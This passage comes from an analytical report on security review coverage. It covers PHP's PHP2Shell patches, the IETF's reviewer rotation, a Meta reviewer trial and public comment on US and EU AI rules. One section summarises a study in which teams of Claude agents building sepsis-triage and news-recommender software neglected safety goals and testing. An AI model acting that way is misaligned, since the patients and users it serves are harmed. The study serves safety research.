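On 11 August, 12 days into that audit, a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the memory flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September. In an article on a later flaw, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026), Constantin says that the researchers used AI.

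These reports confirmed that the flaw was dangerous, and everyone who worked on security at the Foundation made fixing it their top priority. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the proposed fix to 25 September and its final version to 18 October. The fix changed 390 files. PHP released it on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports from Calif and OpenAI, along with a fix for a second critical flaw. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

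The release came a day earlier than planned because news of the flaws had leaked on 20 October. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and Chainguard, a software distributor, released the fix to its own users ahead of everyone else. At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws already. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out, which was also before the leak.

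Hundreds of websites went offline that Wednesday as companies and governments responded. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, used versions too old to receive fixes. The count doesn't show how many of those servers an attacker could have broken into. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. After the project fixes a flaw in its code, the owners of millions of servers still have to install the new version.

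### The follow-up in November

Two days after the emergency release, PHP announced a third related flaw. It affected only an unusual combination of settings, so the developers recommended a workaround and left the fix for the next routine release.

That release, on 19 November, fixed 17 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the patches also dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. At least part of what PHP had treated as resolved in October was therefore still open. A few days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a vulnerability that reopened the same route of attack.

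A change to 390 files could easily miss something even with another year of work, so the rush may not be to blame for the incomplete fix. The extra attention also did some good. PHP Architect's *PHP's November security release* explains that several of the bugs turned up because people were looking closely at the same area, and that nobody had reported attacks using any of the seven critical ones by the day of the release. The behaviour behind one of the seven dated back to PHP 5.6, released in 2014, and the paid auditors ten years later either did not examine it or did not notice it.

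However, this attention tends to cluster. A famous flaw draws researchers to the code around it, just as a new bounty programme draws bounty hunters, but the rest of the codebase may get no more review than before.

### Money bought the discovery, not the decision

A competent developer examined the code and found the memory flaw in 2024, although nobody then understood how serious it was. The flaw was therefore not a coverage gap for most of this period. The failure came at the third stage, because the team neither fixed the flaw nor formally accepted the risk.

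The audit's main benefit should have been a head start of well over a year. Calif and OpenAI found the same underlying problem in 2026 without needing the earlier discovery, so PHP would probably have learned of it that August anyway. But the team lost most of the head start's value by failing to choose a repair. The early drafts may have made the final fix quicker to write, but that isn't clear from the Foundation's account.

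An audit contract usually produces a list of findings, and someone in the project must then decide which ones matter, how to fix them and whose software it is acceptable to break. Even with the Sovereign Tech Agency's money, PHP's security team had to make those decisions itself. More developers would have eased the shortage of expertise, but under a consensus rule each new member can also object to a decision.

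The PHP Foundation argues that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the fix full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. This is plausible, though it comes from a post that also asks companies for money. The Foundation was already paying developers during the stall, but they dropped other work only in August, when they had proof of an attack. The proof, the extra staff and the new priority came within a few months of each other, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

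A funder could ask for more than a list of findings, for example by withholding the last payment until the project had either fixed each serious finding or named a person who accepted the risk and set a date to review it. That condition would have cost very little in 2024. It might not have worked for this flaw, which the developer found after the auditors had reported, so it would also need to cover problems found during repairs.

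### What the PHP Foundation has changed

The Foundation has added three people to its security work. The Alpha-Omega grant pays for a full-time engineer, Volker Dusch, who leads a new team that helps PHP projects sort and handle reports. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help the existing security team with triage and fixes. Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP sturdier by fixing bugs that don't qualify as vulnerabilities. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, explains that such fixes also prevent future reports about the same weaknesses.

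AI tools have increased the number of reports PHP receives, as they have at curl. Between 1 July and 14 October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports, about one a day, that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois says ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses AI models to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. The team still had a backlog in mid-October.

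The change to voting addresses the 2024 failure more directly. The security team has begun changing its processes so that it can decide by majority, but in October the Foundation said this work was unfinished. Majority voting would make a decision more likely, although votes could still split among three repairs, with none getting more than half. A runoff between the top two would solve that. Voting can't supply missing expertise, and a majority may choose a repair that a specialist rightly distrusts.

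Greig reports that the Foundation also says its leaders would now hear "much sooner" about a serious flaw whose fix was stuck. This should help if the fix is stuck for lack of staff, because the leaders can hire people or move them from other work. It is less clear what they could do about a disagreement, since the security team doesn't answer to them. The reform would be stronger if it specified who chooses the repair when the team hasn't done so by a given date.

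### Whether paid maintainers do more security work

PHP is one project, and its security team already included paid people when the fix stalled. Surveys can compare many projects, but they can't easily separate the effect of pay from other differences between the projects. For its 2024 report on the state of open-source maintainers, the company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers, 60% of them unpaid, and found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices.

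This is a relative difference, so its practical size depends on the starting point. If 20% of unpaid maintainers followed a practice, 31% of paid ones would; if 60% of unpaid maintainers did, 93% of paid ones would. An average across practices also doesn't show how much work each one takes. Turning on two-factor login takes a few minutes, while handling vulnerability reports properly takes time every week for as long as the project exists and is much harder to do without pay.

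The survey can't show that pay causes better security. Companies are more likely to pay for projects they already depend on, and those projects tend to be larger, better organised and under more pressure from users. A careful maintainer may also find it easier to attract sponsors. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells companies a service in which it pays maintainers to follow such practices. Better evidence would come from following projects before and after they received money, alongside similar projects that applied but didn't get it.

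Alpha-Omega's Python grants show what a longer-lasting post can do. Alpha-Omega has paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation since 2023, and has also supported security work on PyPI, where programmers download Python packages. PyPI began requiring two-factor login at the start of 2024. This protects everyone who installs a package if an attacker steals its maintainer's password, and it involves tedious work that volunteers often avoid, such as helping people who are locked out of their accounts.

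Alpha-Omega counts the roll-out among the results of its funding, which it has an obvious reason to do. PyPI's administrators had announced the requirement in May 2023, before the new security staff started work, so the money probably did more to help carry out the decision than to prompt it. PHP had nearly the opposite problem, with paid developers available but no decision for them to carry out.

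### The case against relying on funders

Funders tend to choose projects they have heard of. PHP could attract funding from a government agency, Alpha-Omega and OpenAI because so much of the web runs on it. An obscure library may be just as dangerous if thousands of programs include it without their owners knowing, but its maintainer is less likely to have a foundation that can apply for grants. In the coverage model, money can add reviewers to popular items without adding any to unpopular ones.

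An umbrella organisation can partly correct for this. The PHP Foundation wants its new team to support projects with only a few maintainers and to find solutions for those with none. But when Dusch introduced the work in May, big projects and foundational libraries were already on the list for analysis, and Dusch especially wanted to hear from people with the "bandwidth" to collaborate. The projects that most need help are the least likely to have anyone with time to ask for it, so the team would have to look for them, perhaps starting with widely installed packages that nobody has updated for years.

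Grants also end, but software needs review for as long as people use it. Dusch's post was for six months, so a term that began in May would end in November, the month of PHP's second large security release. Scherzer's post is also short-term and funded by the same grant. The Foundation anticipated this problem and made Dusch responsible for planning what happens after the grant. That is sensible, but it means the person hired to deal with an urgent flood of reports must also work out how to keep the work going. Quintin argues that corporations should contribute money and people to open source. Regular contributions from companies that use PHP would suit triage better than a series of grants, though companies can withdraw their sponsorship too.

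Paying some contributors may also change why the others take part. Volunteers who enjoy solving hard problems may feel differently about it when someone else gets a salary for the same work, or they may leave the dull jobs to the paid staff. If the money then stops, the project could have fewer willing volunteers than it started with. But volunteers may also stay longer when paid staff take over the most exhausting work. PHP's mixed team shows that the two groups can work together, but not how many volunteers would have joined or left without the paid developers.

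Even well-known projects can end paid programmes. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, decided in November 2026 to end its paid contributor programme. The decision doesn't prove that pay had harmed the project, and some of the people it paid may carry on without the money. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing how quickly ESLint handles reports, and which parts of its code people review, before and after the payments stop.

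## Internet standards: assigning reviewers by rotation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet, including TCP, which helps data arrive complete and in order, and TLS, which encrypts it. When a draft standard nears approval, the IETF normally assigns a named volunteer to check it for security problems, even if the subject is dull.

Anyone can take part in the IETF. Its community is 53% industry, 22% academia, 9% civil society and 8% government, according to slides from its July 2026 meeting. The IETF gives no stipend or travel money even to its area directors, who supervise broad subjects such as routing and security. They must fund themselves or find a sponsor or employer who will, according to the IETF's *Desired expertise* (2026).

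Employers usually pay, as Salz and Farrel (2023) explain in *Making Less Work for Area Directors*, and some companies think of it as "paying the Internet tax". In March 2023, eight of the 14 area directors worked for one of the world's 2,000 largest companies or a subsidiary of one.

### Who has to read a draft

A working group writes and revises each draft. When the group considers it finished, the area director responsible for the group reads it. Everyone in the IETF can then comment during a "last call". After that, the area directors vote on the draft as the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which holds a conference call every two weeks. If they approve it, editors publish it in the IETF's numbered series of documents, called RFCs.

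| Stage | Who has to read the draft | Who else may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | No one from outside the group | Reviewers whom a chair asks for an early opinion |
| Handover to the steering group | The responsible area director | Other directors |
| Last call | Assigned reviewers from the general and security teams | Anyone, including reviewers from other teams |
| Steering group's vote | The responsible director and a general reviewer | The other directors |

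The general team looks for all kinds of problems and always checks a draft again before the vote, according to the IETF's *draft-sparks-genarea-review-tracker*. Most outside reviewers see a draft late in its development. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (2021) found that the sampled RFCs, approved in 2018, took an average of three years and four months. Working groups accounted for two years and ten months of that, while last call and the steering group's review together took only three to four months.

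The final vote may involve less reading than it appears to. Nottingham (2023), in *IESG Document Review Expectations*, quotes the steering group's guidance that a director may vote "No Objection" if they trust their colleagues and either the draft is outside their expertise or they have no time. Salz and Farrel add that no director has to vote on any given document.

Authors must also include a section on security considerations in every RFC, and the IETF instructs review teams to apply a published standard for writing one. But an author can satisfy the rule with very little thought. Nottingham's draft has two sentences on security, and the second is "Caveat emptor." The joke is harmless in a proposal about office procedure, but a reviewer would have to notice and object to an equally empty section in a draft about encryption.

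### Taking turns

The IETF calls most of its review teams directorates. According to slides for an earlier IETF meeting, the security directorate consists of the chairs of the security area's working groups and "willing alumni". The IETF's instructions for security reviewers describe a pool of about 50 people and about 20 documents a month, so each person should get a new document roughly every two months.

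A secretary assigns reviews about once a week, using software that goes down the list of reviewers in order. Reviewers can tell the software how often they want a turn and when they will be away. One member of the directorate for the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, has set a filter that matches drafts bearing his own name, presumably to avoid reviewing his own work. The instructions invite security reviewers to ask for more work if they are bored.

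A reviewer normally stays with a document through later versions. This saves someone else from learning it, but means that one assignment can turn into several. The reviewer grades the draft on a scale from "Ready" to "Not ready" and sends comments to the directors and authors. The comments are mainly meant to show busy directors which documents need their attention, and they can't block a draft.

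Reviewers can decline an assignment. According to the IETF's *Ops Directorate (opsdir)*, a member of the operations directorate received a draft about monitoring network traffic on 26 October 2026 and declined it the next day, and another member had it a day later. In the Internet directorate, which covers addressing and related subjects, the chairs may also reassign a document if a reviewer misses the deadline without a valid reason, according to the IETF's guide to that team.

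Review requests that nobody takes can lapse. The operations directorate received one such request in June 2026 with a deadline in mid-July, and closed it at the end of September as "Overtaken by events". A December 2025 copy of the IETF's *Internet of Things Directorate (iotdir)* lists two reviews that an area director had requested in the spring of 2024. Both still had no reviewer, although the steering group had long since approved the documents and the editors had published them.

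### How many reviews arrive, and when

The public tracker shows whether assigned volunteers complete their reviews. *Secdir Statistics IETF 123* (Kivinen, 2025) counts 302 security review assignments between July 2024 and July 2025. Reviewers completed 51% on time and 23% late, failed to complete 17%, and still had time left on the other 9%. *Secdir Statistics IETF 122* (Kivinen, 2025), which covers an earlier, overlapping year, also reports that 17% were not completed.

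The table compares these figures with counts from the IETF's *DNS Directorate (dnsdir)* for the year to November 2026 and from the operations directorate's page for the month to late October 2026. It leaves out assignments that were still open.

| Team | Closed assignments | Completed | Average days to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 276 | 82% | 11.5 |
| DNS | 57 | 93% | 9.1 |
| Operations | 13 | 92% | 20.5 |

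The operations figures cover a single month, and half of the completed reviews were early reviews, some with deadlines a month away. Even so, five of the twelve reviews were late. The DNS team may do better because it receives only some of the IETF's drafts, mostly on subjects its members know well, whereas the security team tries to review every draft.

In the coverage model earlier, assigning 20 reviewers to 20 risks left two unexamined on average if each reviewer had a one-in-ten chance of not doing the work. IETF security reviewers fail to complete nearly one assignment in five, which would leave almost four unexamined. This probably overstates the problem at the IETF, because Kivinen counts assignments rather than documents that ended up with no security review, and an assignment that one person declines may go to another.

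A review can also come too late to be useful. According to the instructions for security reviewers, comments rarely help after the steering group has held its call. On 29 October 2026, an operations review was 14 days overdue, and the steering group had already approved the draft. One review in the IETF's *HTTP Directorate (httpdir)*, which covers the protocol for loading web pages, took 100 days.

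Nevertheless, the rota produces a good deal of useful work. Of the 225 security reviews that Kivinen counts as complete, 43 (19%) reported issues or judged the draft not ready. Another 66 raised only minor points. Volunteers might have found the same problems without a rota, but it's hard to believe they would have chosen to do all 225 reviews.

### Which concerns get a turn

*Desired expertise* mentions standing teams for subjects including operations, DNS, routing, transport protocols, the Internet of Things and YANG, a language for describing how to configure network equipment. In a 2020 email, a member of the security directorate doubted that any teams except the security and general ones actively tried to review every draft. Other teams depend more on someone noticing that a draft concerns them.

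Privacy and human rights don't appear to have standing teams of this kind. Privacy is formally part of the security area, so a security reviewer may well consider it, but nobody is assigned by rotation to review drafts specifically for privacy. The July 2026 slides list research groups for both subjects in the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation that does longer-term work. A research group can develop methods and publish advice, but that doesn't ensure that a named person reads each draft before the vote.

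A team can also keep its name while its duties shrink. Until July 2025, the Internet directorate's official description required it to have two reviewers review every draft from its own area and to check all other areas' drafts for anything relevant. Members had to say within 72 hours whether they would do a review, and directors could remove those who didn't do their share. The IETF's *Internet Area Directorate (intdir)* records that an area director then replaced this text with a description under which secretaries assign reviews on request but don't have to search for relevant drafts.

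The team may have stopped following the old rules years before, in which case the change only made the description accurate. The team also grew from 28 to 49 reviewers on one day that August. But more reviewers don't help a relevant draft if nobody thinks to request a review.

### Readers of last resort

When no specialist has read a draft, the area directors are the last people who might catch a problem. They also have too much to read. The 2023 job description, which Nottingham quotes, told candidates to expect about 500 pages of drafts every two weeks. By 2026 the figure was 400. This probably wasn't a recent improvement, because Salz and Farrel report that in the year to March 2023 the steering group had already asked for agendas of no more than 400 pages. Such a limit protects directors but can delay drafts. Some were waiting more than fifty days for their first review by a director.

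At three minutes a page, reading 400 pages would take ten hours a week. Many directors set aside at least 15 hours for the whole job, and some up to 30, but the job also includes overseeing 10 to 15 working groups, managing volunteers, and attending meetings. A director who gives it 15 hours therefore can't read every page carefully without neglecting other duties.

Nottingham thinks the expectations are unclear as well as heavy. The steering group's rules let directors skip a detailed review, yet many participants believe that directors should read everything. Nottingham proposes that directors concentrate on what a draft means for their own area, and vote "No Objection" without further review if they judge that it has no implications for that area. They could also rely on experts, but would remain responsible for the result. Nottingham therefore warns against simply handing the job to a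 directorate of volunteers, whom the IETF can't hold accountable in the same way.

Salz and Farrel would go further and let only one director from each area vote, with the directorate's review as the default position. That would save a lot of reading but give much more weight to a review by whoever happened to be next on a list.

The problem has outlasted both proposals. In March 2025 the chair of the committee that fills these posts wrote that nominees were getting harder to find. Rob (2025), replying in *Changes to Area Director role over time*, noted that most directors spend a fairly significant amount of time reading other areas' documents. By July 2026 the IETF was publishing a dashboard of directors' workloads and charts of how long drafts had been waiting. Its latest community survey still identified slow progress as an unresolved concern.

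### Why consistency is harder to share out

More volunteers could relieve directors of some, but not all, of this work. *On reviews* (2013), a message to the IETF's discussion list, distinguishes checking a document's quality from checking its consistency with everything else. A quality reviewer asks whether the document is clear and describes something that works. This takes a good understanding of one problem, so 20 people can check 20 documents at the same time.

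A consistency reviewer asks how the document interacts with other drafts, earlier standards and equipment already in use. Two sound documents can still conflict, for example by using the same message field for different purposes. Someone has to know about both documents to notice the conflict.

Twenty documents form 190 pairs. If four reviewers take five documents each, each reviewer sees ten pairs, for a total of 40. In the other 150 pairs, or 79%, no reviewer reads both documents. Most of those pairs will contain unrelated documents, but nobody can be sure which pairs matter without knowing something about both documents. A new draft might also conflict with one of the thousands of RFCs the IETF has already published.

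*On reviews* suggests getting more and earlier quality reviews from volunteers so that directors can save their time for consistency. It also proposes that the tracker show which areas have reviewed a document and which sections each reviewer read in detail. This would improve any review system, because a tracker that only marks a review "Completed" doesn't distinguish someone who read the whole draft from someone who read only the part they understood.

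### Whether naming a person makes a difference

The IETF has no comparison group of drafts without assigned reviewers, so its records can't show how much the rota helps. Meta ran a randomised trial that comes closer to measuring this. Programmers at Meta must get at least one colleague to approve each change to the company's code. They can ask a particular person or a whole team. A request to a team creates the volunteer's dilemma, because each member may expect someone else to respond.

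*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 experiment that randomly divided about 12,500 programmers into two groups. In one group, review requests to teams worked as before. In the other, software also named one person, chosen at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Naming someone cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. That time includes waiting for a reviewer but excludes the time the programmer spent revising the code.

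The researchers found no significant difference in how long reviewers spent looking at each change, so there was no sign that they were rushing. One employee worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but the researchers found no significant delay in changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for all requests that went only to a team.

The trial is strong evidence that naming a reviewer gets reviews done sooner, but it didn't measure whether reviewers found more defects. It is also weak evidence about coverage, because changes at Meta needed approval whether or not the software named a reviewer. Naming one might matter more where reviews are optional. But Meta's reviewers were paid employees with colleagues waiting for an answer, and an IETF volunteer can refuse more easily.

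The software also chose people who knew the work. It gave the most weight to how much time a reviewer had spent looking at the same programmer's earlier changes and how many reviews that reviewer usually received. The trial therefore tested naming a suitable reviewer rather than the next one on a list.

### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI models in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

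In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. In a second task, building a news recommender, the goal of limiting misinformation conflicted with the goal of attracting views.

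Teams generally did worse on safety than single agents. With the model Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The researchers then tried several other ways of organising the team. In one, the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

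| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Neither telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This fits the volunteer's dilemma quite well, although agents may hold back for different reasons than people do.

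Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software and to try to fix the harm they saw. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. This isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed these behaviours.

The benefit also varied by model and task. Naming a lead raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made almost no difference with Claude Opus 4.1. In the news task, naming a lead did very little on its own. A higher safety score didn't always mean better software, since a program that treated every patient would catch every sepsis case at enormous expense.

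Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Unlike IETF reviewers, their safety lead could fix the problem itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming a safety lead from the effect of giving it authority over the whole system. The results support doing both, preferably with a written statement of what the system must achieve.

### Drafts that never reach the list

A rotation system can assign reviewers only to the documents entered into it. In February 2020, a draft about securing the protocol that computers use to set their clocks entered last call, but the tracker failed to pick it up, so the security directorate's secretary left it out when assigning reviewers six days later. The mistake was discovered in March only because someone asked why the draft had no security reviewer (IETF mailing list, 2020).

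In the exchange *Missing secdir assignment for draft-ietf-ntp-using-nts-for-ntp?* (IETF, 2020), a participant named Ben suspected that the same fault had affected other teams. Another participant suggested counting an existing review by Sandra as the official one, so an unassigned reviewer may have covered the gap that the rota left. A monthly comparison of drafts in last call with drafts that have reviewers would catch such errors.

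The rotation also depends on whoever runs it. In June 2012, security reviewers received twelve new assignments after hearing nothing for several weeks. The IETF's *Assignments* (2012) told them they hadn't missed anything, because the assignments "just went on walkabout". A few older assignments were still unfinished.

### When the assigned reviewer isn't the right one

Rotation spreads work fairly, but it can send a document to a reviewer who knows little about the subject. The security directorate partly intends this, since one of its aims is to show reviewers what other parts of the IETF are doing. A newcomer may ask a basic question that the authors have stopped asking, but may also miss a flaw that a specialist would see at once.

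In another trial at Meta, Rigby and colleagues put fairness ahead of expertise by reordering suggested reviewers to favour people with less review work. Programmers skipped unsuitable people and looked further down the list, so the share of changes for which they picked the first suggestion fell from 30% to 20%. The top-ranked reviewer's workload fell by 18%, far less than the 73% the researchers had predicted from past data. The IETF could similarly let reviewers swap documents before anyone starts reading, as long as every document still had a reviewer.

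Speed is harder to judge. Eight of the 53 completed DNS reviews took one day, which could mean that the reviewer was prompt, the draft was short, or nobody read it very closely. In the security directorate, 52% of reviews came back "Ready", meaning that the reviewer had no real comments. That could be because the draft was good or because the reviewer missed its problems.

The IETF could estimate how many problems its security reviews miss by sending a random tenth of drafts to a second reviewer who couldn't see the first review. At the current rate, this would add about 23 reviews a year for a pool of about 50 people. Suppose the first reviewers found 10 problems in these drafts and the second reviewers found 8, including 4 of the first 10. The second reviewers would have caught 40% of the problems the first group found. If they also caught 40% of all the problems, there would be about 20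 in total. The two groups together would have found 14, so both would have missed about 6. The true number missed would probably be higher, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones.

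## Who takes part in public comment and AI rule-writing

US federal agencies publish a draft rule and take comments from whoever chooses to respond, whereas the IETF assigns someone to read each draft standard.

In this procedure, called notice and comment, an agency announces a proposed rule and sets a period in which anyone may comment on it. The agency must answer the significant points before it issues the final rule, or a court may strike it down. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that agencies propose an average of 3,700 rules a year.

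Agencies sometimes skip the public comment stage. Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013) describes a GAO review covering 2003 to 2010. Agencies published 568 major rules in that period, meaning rules that could affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. They issued about 35% of these without first publishing a proposal for comment.

### How many people comment

The Sunlight Foundation's *Most regulations get little attention* (2012) counted comments on the government's shared website and found that 89% of that year's regulations with at least one comment had 100 or fewer. Including regulations with no comments would make that share higher.

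At the other extreme, the 2017 net neutrality proposal, on whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike, drew 22 million comments after the television host John Oliver and others urged people to write in. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, millions of the comments were fraudulent or computer-generated.

A single rule that draws millions of comments can distort the average. If one rule drew 22 million comments and each of the year's other 3,699 rules drew 100, the average would be about 6,000 per rule, and that one rule would account for 98% of the total. The counts can also be wrong. News outlets reported 500,000 comments on a recent proposal about federal grants, but the blog post *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the website's counter is easy to inflate and that the real number was probably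 close to 50,000.

If the docket (the public file on a rule) is empty, nobody can tell from it whether outsiders read the rule and were content or never heard of it. Many rules are routine, and a company that likes a draft may see no reason to write. The agency's own staff have examined the text even if no outsider has.

### Many comments, few points

The political scientist Judge-Lord matched the text of millions of comments using methods similar to plagiarism detection, and found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of them. Most were public interest groups trying to widen a dispute, and companies posing as ordinary citizens accounted for very little. Judge-Lord's chapter *Public Pressure* explains that these groups also concentrate on a small portion of policies.

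In the coverage model, people who send the same letter count as making a single choice. Suppose a proposed rule has 40 provisions. A campaign sends 200,000 identical letters about one provision, and 30 companies send detailed comments on 12 others. The rule would receive among the most comments of any that year, but no outsider would have commented on 27 of its provisions.

Mass comment campaigns also show an agency how strongly people feel, and they may bring in politicians. Judge-Lord's chapter *Policy Influence* reports that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress. However, legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups run most mass campaigns.

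### Whose comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on just over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. The rules drew an average of roughly 50 comments each, so the sample mostly describes ordinary rule-making, where coverage is thinnest. Earlier studies had found less bias. The result also doesn't show why agencies listened to businesses, which may have sent better evidence or asked for changes that officials already favoured.

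*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air pollution, provides some support for the first explanation. Regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments in the 90 proceedings it examined and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protect sent only a few general comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

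Competent people examined those technical provisions, so by a strict definition there was no coverage gap, but nearly all of them had the same interest. A chemical company will notice an emission limit that is too strict and has no reason to point out one that is too lax. Someone living near a chemical plant has the opposite interest but usually lacks the expertise, and gains too little individually to pay for an expert.

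Later work gives a more mixed picture:

- Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, looked at rules that attracted a lot of public attention. Agencies readily clarified their wording on request, but were less willing to change the substance and least willing to accept a challenge to a rule's legal basis.
- GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 offices at ten agencies, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. The offices were describing their own conduct, and GAO had picked agencies that receive many comments, so it cautions against applying the result elsewhere.
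- Maraam Dwidar, whom the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* interviewed, found that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of organisations with different kinds of members.

Besides commenting, outside groups can lobby the White House office that reviews important rules. The Center for Progressive Reform summarises a study by Haeder and Yackee in which more lobbying at this stage was associated with more extensive changes, and the process tended to favour business. A group that has the resources to write one comment but not to follow the rule through White House review may miss the stage at which the text changes.

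### Looking for the people who don't comment

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends better procedures to other agencies, has tried to widen participation. It commissioned a survey of how agencies reach people beyond the required comment period. The researchers describe the survey in The Regulatory Review's *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2019). The resulting ACUS recommendation, also titled *Public Engagement in Rulemaking*, advises agencies to save extra outreach for rules that are complex, controversial or likely to affect many different interests. It also advises them to consider their resources and whether they would otherwise miss information or views.

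ACUS reasons that extra outreach is unlikely to produce useful information about rules of little public interest. Focusing outreach on rules that attract more interest is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but some rules attract little interest because the people they affect don't know about them. An agency that uses public attention to decide where to seek more comments may therefore overlook the rules with the most missing commenters.

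Asking particular people to comment is more promising than issuing another open invitation, which will mostly attract those who already follow the agency's work. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2025) includes a recommendation on consulting state, local and tribal governments. An agency can list those governments, contact them and record which ones reply, much as the IETF tracks its reviewers.

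There is little evidence about what this advice has achieved. ACUS can recommend outreach but can't order it. Counting extra comments would not show whether outreach worked, since a campaign could produce thousands without raising a new point. A better test would be to take similar rules, add targeted outreach to a random half of them, and compare how many provisions in each half received a substantive comment from someone other than a regulated company.

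### A thousand participants and one AI code

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose four risks *Bench-2-CoP* used to sort benchmarks, drew far more outside participation than most American rules do. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups.

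The European Commission planned three rounds of comment on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in which participants could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The Commission's announcement, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), dates the first draft to 14 November and the second to 19 December. If the first round kept to the plan, the experts had about three weeks to review the written comments and write the second draft. Comments on the third draft were due by 30 March 2025, and the final code appeared that July.

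With 1,000 people divided evenly between four groups, giving everyone two minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours per group, so written comments mattered a great deal. A two-week deadline for those comments suits an organisation with lawyers and engineers already following the process, but a small charity may need that long just to find someone who can understand the draft.

Companies that build the models also had their own meetings. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised them dedicated workshops, although the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on others' models to further discussions. There is a good case for talking separately to the few companies that would have to apply the code, because they know which tests are practical, but nobody else can respond to what they say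 in those meetings.

An investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobbying papers, concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025). In June 2025, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* on a planned complaint that consultancies helping the Commission had conflicts of interest. Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

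Industry also complained. One lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The American government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the draft. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* describes dissatisfaction on both sides. This is weak evidence that the draft was balanced, since each side had reason to press for more whatever the draft contained.

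### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in 2021 to write these standards.

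Nobody publishes a list of the committee's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
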